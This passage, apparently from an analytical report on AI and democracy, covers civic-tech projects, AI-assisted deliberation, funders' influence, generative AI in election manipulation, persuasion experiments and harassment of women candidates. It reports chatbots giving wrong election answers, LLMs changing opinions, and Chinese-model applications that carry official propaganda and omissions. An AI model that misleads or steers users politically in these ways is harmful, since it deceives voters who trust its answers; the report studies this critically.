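Money is a large part of the difficulty. People have to label samples of text by hand, and lawyers or other specialists have to check the results, which can cost more than the technology. Campagnucci complained that donors prefer finished products to this work. Cloud services charge in dollars, so they become more expensive when the Brazilian currency falls. Agencies also change their formats often, so the project has to adapt its models. Campagnucci also warned that language software handled Portuguese poorly and that chatbots invented answers. LLMs have improved greatly since 2024, so these technical problems are probably smaller now, but someone still has to collect the documents and verify what a model extracts.

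Querido Diário was still running in 2026 and seeking regular donations to maintain its infrastructure. The Digital Public Goods Alliance has listed it as a digital public good since October 2023. The alliance last approved it in January 2025, and Open Knowledge Brasil applied for renewal a year later. According to the project's own statement in the listing, Brazil's Ministry of Finance uses the tool to monitor municipal publications. If so, a watchdog's tool is also useful to the state, but this doesn't show how often citizens use it to hold mayors to account.

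The project also has a privacy problem because gazettes contain personal data. A reviewer for the alliance failed it on privacy and applicable laws in August 2023, though it passed that October. Open Knowledge Brasil argues that the law makes gazettes public and that people should complain to the city that published them. But a civil servant's leave is much easier to find in a searchable database than in a PDF on a city website.

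### AI-assisted deliberation

Miller's essay is about using AI to help large groups discuss a question and reach a decision. Polis, an online platform that predates LLMs, maps participants by the opinions they express and promotes ideas that gain support across opposing groups. Taiwanese civic hackers used it after the Sunflower protests of 2014 in a process called vTaiwan, which helped shape new laws. LLMs can add summaries and translation. Polis co-founder Colin Megill says a high-quality Polis process costs around $100,000, and he expects automated reporting to reduce that sharply.

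In Libya, the United Nations used another platform, Remesh, to ask people in a conflict zone for their views and their reactions to other people's views. Software identified the themes that mattered within and across groups, and the results informed the process that produced a unity government in 2021. Miller acknowledges that the sample was not fully representative because internet access was unequal. The example shows that mediators can reach people who would otherwise go unheard, but it is hard to know how much their answers affected the settlement.

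Miller acknowledges that a model can distort what participants said, hostile groups can manipulate an online forum, and a search for consensus can push minority views aside. The hardest problem is authority. Taiwanese legislator Karen Yu told him that such platforms "don't have any kind of real authority" because parliament still passes the laws. Miller therefore sees more promise in unions, parties and protest movements. This seems right for unions and parties, whose members already have a recognized claim to influence decisions, but less obviously so for a leaderless protest, where nobody has settled who belongs. Miller also suggests linking deliberation to blockchain organizations that carry out their members' votes automatically. This would give decisions force, but it would also make manipulated ones harder to stop.

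### Whether civic tools last

Civil society organizations have continued to build AI tools since the Forum's report. CIVICUS describes a South African chatbot, Zuzi, that informs survivors of gender-based violence about their rights, and a Tunisian archive that lets readers search 22 years of independent journalism in three languages. In Senegal, voters could use a platform called Jangat to compare candidates' programmes in the 2024 election. These cases show that African groups can build such tools with limited resources. CIVICUS gives no usage figures or measured effects, so the cases are weak evidence that the tools changed what officials or voters did.

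Groups that build civic tools also have to keep them running, and even an established platform can close. Mendes (2026), in *TB and Abraji close the largest data repository*, reports that two Brazilian groups closed Achados e Pedidos in January 2026 after nine years. It was the largest repository of requests and responses under Brazil's access-to-information law and had collected thousands of requests.

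Datasets may be a safer investment than applications. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, published training data in ten African languages that helps software recognize the names of people, places and organizations. Other developers can use the data even if the original project closes, which supports Campagnucci's complaint that donors tend to fund the part of the work that is easiest to show and may be the first to disappear.

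### Who pays for inclusion

NED, which invites groups from the Global South to discuss unequal power, gets most of its money from the US Congress. Critics have long argued that a body funded this way can't be neutral. The sociologist William Robinson argued in *Promoting Polyarchy* (1996) that US democracy programs, including NED's, support limited forms of democracy that leave elites in control and serve US interests. In August 2024, China's foreign ministry more crudely accused NED of subverting other governments on Washington's behalf. NED replies that it is a private organization and that its independent board, not the government, decides what to fund.

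Beijing has an obvious motive for attacking an organization that supports its critics, but Robinson's argument doesn't depend on Beijing's. The 2025 funding cutoff is evidence for both sides. An administration that saw NED as a reliable instrument would be unlikely to cut off its money, but an organization that has to furlough most of its staff when Washington stops paying is not independent in practice.

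The findings about exclusion don't depend on NED alone, since CIVICUS and the five coalitions at the UN dialogue reported similar barriers. Funding is more likely to affect which subjects a convener chooses. The surveillance purchases that Kerley names in the 2023 report were in Serbia, Argentina and Mauritius, and none were in the United States. That doesn't prove bias, because a mostly Latin American workshop may explain the choice. By contrast, one of CIVICUS's three case studies in 2026 covered Israel's use of AI in Gaza and the West Bank, a subject that would be awkward for an organization that depends on Congress for funding.

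Some of the Forum's own participants complained that other funders have preferences too. Verma told CIVICUS that money is plentiful for work on AI safety or regulation in India, but that funders lose interest when researchers ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all. This is a serious problem for the advice that CSOs should sometimes reject AI, because a group that does so may lose its grant. Even the Global Index relies on money from the Canadian and British governments.

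A convener can make this influence easier to judge, though it can't remove it. The Forum could publish how it chose whom to invite and let participants from the Global South set the agenda. It could not always name everyone who attended, since some activists would face reprisals at home for attending a US-funded event.

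## Generative AI and information integrity

The Forum's 2023 report largely did not discuss the effects of generative AI on public information, and Saab took up the subject in June 2024. She focuses on information integrity, which means that people can find accurate information and judge where it comes from. She defines information manipulation as an intentional and coordinated attempt by authoritarian regimes or their proxies to secretly influence public attitudes and behaviour. The material used is often genuine but edited or taken out of context.

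Manipulation of this kind can have an immediate purpose, such as damaging a candidate, but Saab thinks its longer-term purpose is to weaken the belief that people can know what is true. Her subtitle, "How Generative AI Supercharges Information Manipulation", is bolder than her text, where she writes that it may be too early to tell whether the technology gives authoritarian powers a decisive advantage.

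### Saab's argument and cases

Propagandists used to choose between a few convincing fakes and many crude ones, because good fakes took time and skill. Saab argues that generative AI largely removes this trade-off. It also lets propagandists automate much of the writing and posting, so a campaign needs fewer people. Earlier campaigns aimed at broad groups, but generative AI could let propagandists tailor a message to one person using data scraped from social media.

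Her cases vary in how firmly they establish that anyone used AI, and for what:

| Case | Reported use of generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, September 2023 | Fake audio of a candidate, released during the media silence before the vote | Documented, but Saab names no culprit |
| Indonesia, 2024 | Prabowo Subianto's campaign presented the former general as a "cuddly grandfather" | Documented |
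| Pakistan, 2023–24 | Imran Khan's party faked a speech by its jailed leader | Documented |
| Taiwan, January 2024 | Accounts linked to China spread videos based on a book smearing the ruling party's leaders | AI use likely in the videos, suspected in the book |
| Germany, 2023–24 | A Russian-backed network posted through more than 50,000 fake accounts | German authorities suspected AI use |
| Russian-language Telegram | An automated network of 130 channels and 13 websites reposted political news | Documented by a NATO research centre |
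| China | Researchers were designing "precision cognitive attacks" on individuals | Deployment speculative |

The table shows solid evidence that people make fakes with AI, weaker evidence that states use it to automate whole campaigns, and only a forecast about messages tailored to individuals. None of the cases shows that AI affected an election result. In Taiwan, the party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature, and Saab acknowledges that linking the outcome to AI is difficult.

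The Indonesian and Pakistani cases also fit her definition poorly, because domestic politicians used AI to campaign for themselves. Khan's party openly used it to get around his imprisonment. At the report's launch, Vittoria Elliott of *Wired* described a similar benefit, citing the Belarusian opposition's AI "candidate". According to Engelken, Elliott said exiled politicians could use such satire and outreach to communicate with voters in closed societies without putting themselves at risk. Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation described how deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) spread falsehoods about candidates in Pakistan's election and played on voters' biases.

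### Detection and fact-checking

Saab thinks CSOs can use the same technology in response. Gwara Media in Kharkiv, Ukraine, runs a chatbot called Perevirka that lets people submit suspicious texts, pictures, videos or links. If Gwara has already investigated the item, the sender gets an immediate answer. Otherwise, human fact-checkers investigate it, using generative AI for the initial research. Cofacts, a Taiwanese volunteer community, was experimenting with AI replies that suggest how users might verify a claim themselves. Meedan, an international nonprofit, already used older AI to match similar messages to existing fact-checks, and was testing whether generative AI could predict the forms a false claim would take.

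Other tools look for campaigns. The Ukrainian company LetsData monitors thousands of websites and social media platforms for early signs of Russian operations. It used to spend weeks retraining its software for new languages and platforms, but with generative AI it can follow a new narrative without that retraining. Democracy Reporting International, Saab's employer, uses generative AI to train detection models for its Disinfo Radar project.

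These examples show that AI can save fact-checkers time. Saab also cites experts who think democratic groups may gain more from it than authoritarians do, but she doesn't compare their gains. One reason to doubt this claim is that fact-checkers have to verify what a model produces before publishing it, while propagandists don't. Saab herself wants human review throughout any such project. She notes that many CSOs can't afford data scientists, that academics and companies own most of the detection models, and that no detector is fully reliable.

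Saab recommends that CSOs experiment with generative AI, disclose their use of it and continue to lead in exposing manipulation. Together with governments and companies, they should establish whether content is authentic and tell the public who is behind a campaign and why. Public warnings can prepare people for AI fakes, but Saab cautions that too many warnings may lead people to distrust authentic material.

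### Does more content matter?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) reject the idea that a flood of AI content will upend elections. They point out that a false story has no effect unless somebody sees it, and voters' attention was already scarce. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust. Those who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it, so a larger supply changes little if they could already find as much as they wanted.

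In *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, published in the National Endowment for Democracy's journal, Jackson and Woolley (2025) similarly urged readers to turn from the 2024 elections to longer-term risks. The Spanish edition of their essay, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), lists many uses of AI in 2024, including chatbots that imitated politicians and fake newspapers full of generated text. They nevertheless conclude that producing more content has limited value on a saturated internet, and that persuading people of what they already believe doesn't require sophisticated technology.

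The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases in a database of AI use in elections, and deceptive intent in the other 39. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently aimed to improve their materials rather than mislead voters. The database can only include uses that somebody noticed, so it is a poor guide to covert operations.

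The German case is Saab's best evidence about scale. Between 20 December 2023 and 20 January 2024, investigators at the German foreign ministry found more than a million German-language posts, and on some days about two every second. Saab judges that the operation would probably have been impossible without generative AI. But the accounts averaged roughly twenty posts each over the month, and an older example suggests that much simpler software can produce such numbers. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 22 million public comments on internet rules, and according to Jackson and Woolley, one computer science student was responsible for about a third of them.

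Generative AI can make each message different, which probably makes a network harder to spot, but it doesn't supply an audience. The Telegram network in Saab's report reached about 50,000 people a month, a small audience for 143 outlets. Russia's budget also suggests that distribution remains expensive. In Sheives and colleagues' *Testing the Limits*, the political scientist Alexander Cooley reports that the Kremlin's draft 2026 budget raised spending on mass media and propaganda by 6.6 percent, to a record $1.78 billion. Russian state media maintain at least 58 bureaus abroad and have at least 99 agreements to share content with other outlets.

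The sceptical case is weaker outside established democracies. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems and accept that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information, as is the case in many of the countries the Forum studies. For example, Caroline Costello and William Nee report in their chapter on China in *Testing the Limits* that in 2025 the US embassy in Botswana expected Russia's Sputnik and China's Xinhua to become the main sources of international news there once US-backed alternatives had gone.

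### Can AI change minds?

Political persuasion is difficult with or without AI. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how favourably people viewed the candidates.

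Experiments also offer little support for Saab's expectation that individually tailored messages will work better. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, persuaded people, but that messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive on average than generic ones. Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people to rate how persuasive a message is than when they measure whether people's opinions changed. Saab cites a study by Almog Simchon and colleagues as evidence of the power of microtargeting, but that study used persuasiveness ratings.

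Campaigns would also need current data about each voter and a way to deliver the message. AI makes advertisements cheaper to write, but a campaign still has to pay a platform to show them. After the 2024 US elections, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs found that most campaign teams used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails, partly because staff didn't know how to use it for more.

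When people argue with an LLM, it can respond to their particular objections, and several experiments have found that these conversations substantially change opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. Its own experiments tested whether people would also act. After talking to an AI about a political issue, participants could sign a petition, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The conversations also had sizable effects on behaviour.

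This is the best evidence against the view that AI persuasion will remain trivial. Signing a petition takes more commitment than ticking a box on an attitude scale, but is still much easier than changing one's vote weeks later. The larger problem is that participants in these studies generally talk to the AI because researchers pay them to, whereas a propagandist has to find people willing to have the conversation. Simon and Altay cite research by Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders under forced exposure but that traditional campaign methods were still easier to scale.

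It is also unclear how well the results apply to falsehoods. In a study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with an LLM greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories, but not in true ones such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. This suggests that the model persuaded people partly because the facts supported its arguments. The finding is only partly reassuring, because a model can also select accurate facts to support a dubious conclusion, as Simon and Altay concede. Much of the manipulation Saab describes already works that way.

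### Moldova and Georgia

Russia used AI in its campaign to defeat President Maia Sandu and a referendum on joining the European Union in Moldova's 2024 elections. Cooley describes the effort as perhaps Russia's most ambitious electoral interference of the decade. The campaign circulated deepfake audio and recruited Moldovans to produce false AI-generated news stories. Some claimed that the government planned to falsify the results, others that Sandu was linked to child trafficking. The Russian Orthodox Church amplified the messages against her and the EU.

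Money was at least as important as AI-generated news. Moldovan police accused the fugitive politician Ilan Shor of bringing in at least $39 million from a Russian bank for interference and vote-buying. His network reportedly paid as many as 130,000 people, about a tenth of the electorate, in cash or through Russian payment cards. That would be about $300 each if all the money went to them. If the operation could have changed minds cheaply with generated news, it would hardly have needed to spend so much on buying votes, and even the AI-generated stories required recruits.

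Cooley considers the operation a failure. Sandu won the November run-off with 55 percent, and her party kept its majority in the parliamentary elections of September 2025. But the referendum passed by a margin of just 0.7 percent, and there is no way to tell from the result how many votes the bribes changed, let alone how many the deepfakes did. The sceptics are right that people overestimated AI's role in 2024, but even an average effect close to zero could have mattered in a vote this close.

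Cooley argues that Russia needed much less in Georgia because it could work through the ruling Georgian Dream party, which controlled the administration and had already adopted a Russian-style law on "foreign agents". Before the October 2024 parliamentary elections, Russian-backed propagandists spread claims that the West was preparing violent protests or a coup. The party kept its majority amid allegations of fraud and intimidation. Simon and Altay warn that attention to AI can distract from threats like these, including state oppression, attacks on journalists and the intimidation of election officials.

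The 2026 report retains some of Saab's language. Kevin Sheives, the Forum's director, writes in the overview that advanced technologies have "supercharged" foreign governments' ability to exert antidemocratic influence across borders. The chapters describe AI less dramatically, as one component of operations that also rely on money, criminal networks and friendly governments. Sheives describes China's electoral interference as limited, because Beijing's economic leverage works on whoever is in power. Cooley expects Russia to keep combining money, local microtargeting and AI-generated content, which seems likely because it has already done so.

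### Chatbots as sources

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election already gives it the attention that propagandists struggle to get. The answer can mislead even if no one intends it to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's review of 78 cases classified a chatbot's wrong answer to a genuine question as non-deceptive. This fairly describes the intent, but a wrong polling date harms a voter just as much when it is unintentional.

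In an international survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and information in 2024, and 27 percent trusted it for that purpose. Generative AI is growing fast, so these old figures are a weak basis for predicting chatbots' influence now. Simon and Altay expect people to trust AI more as its accuracy improves.

Costello and Nee argue that developers outside China adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, and take on the built-in censorship and propaganda with them. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and adjust them. By their account, Chinese models rose from 1.2 percent of the world's weekly use of open-weight AI to 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, and cost users 10 to 20 times less than foreign competitors. The China Media Project, a research group, tested ten applications built on Chinese models and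 found that none was completely free of the official Chinese line. The biases extended to subjects beyond China, such as the invasion of Ukraine, Kenyan politics and human rights in India.

Ten applications are a small sample, the usage figure excludes closed models such as ChatGPT, and a biased answer doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Skilled developers can alter an open-weight model, though Costello and Nee argue that most lack the resources to remove the censorship. Still, this channel avoids the main obstacle in the sceptics' account, which is finding an audience. Beijing doesn't need to attract readers to a fake news site if people put their questions to an application whose developer has never checked what the model leaves out. Omissions are also harder to notice than false claims, so users have less reason to discount the source.

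For the Forum, how accurately AI systems answer political questions in different languages is a more pressing research question than how many deepfakes exist. Researchers could ask the same questions in several languages and compare the answers with independent sources. Tests in English alone would reveal little about the answers users get in Swahili or Indonesian.

### Trust and the liar's dividend

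Some experts Saab cites think the loss of trust may be generative AI's most powerful long-term effect on democracy. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as AI-made. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend, and it doesn't require anyone to have made a deepfake.

Jackson and Conroy (2024), in *Apocalypse later?*, give the example of Donald Trump's false claim in August 2024 that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of a large crowd at one of her events. The episode shows that politicians dismiss real images as AI-generated, but not that doing so persuades people who didn't already distrust Harris. Trump had also disputed the size of crowds long before generative AI was available.

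Simon and Altay offer a reason to think the damage will be limited. People judge a video largely by who vouches for it, so they trust a blurry clip that the BBC has authenticated more than a sharp one from a stranger. This protection depends on trusted news organizations, and it fails where they have collapsed or the government owns them. Jackson and Woolley fear that AI will also weaken news organizations financially, because chatbots and AI summaries take readers away from the sites that do the reporting. If they are right, generative AI could harm information integrity more by reducing journalists' income than by imitating their work.

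Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy, and Saab has a similar fear of overemphasis. The subtitle of her report is a small example of the problem. Telling people who is behind a campaign, as she advises, is better than warning them about deepfakes in general, because it gives them a reason to doubt a particular source without doubting everything else.

### Harassment

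Generative AI can harm women candidates in ways that election results don't measure well. At the launch of Saab's report, Dad argued that generative AI is used to target women candidates unequally in deeply patriarchal societies. Jackson and Woolley also report that women running for office in 2024 were victims of AI-generated intimate images. Such images harm the women depicted even if no voter believes they are real, and may deter other women from running. Dad also criticized researchers for paying too little attention to privacy in the training of AI models, which can draw on people's personal data.

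Sheives lists AI-generated harassment among the tools that authoritarian governments use against critics abroad, and notes that it often targets women dissidents and the female relatives of male dissidents. Arguments about the limits of mass persuasion don't apply to this harassment, because the attacker has to frighten or exhaust only one person, who will almost certainly see the material.
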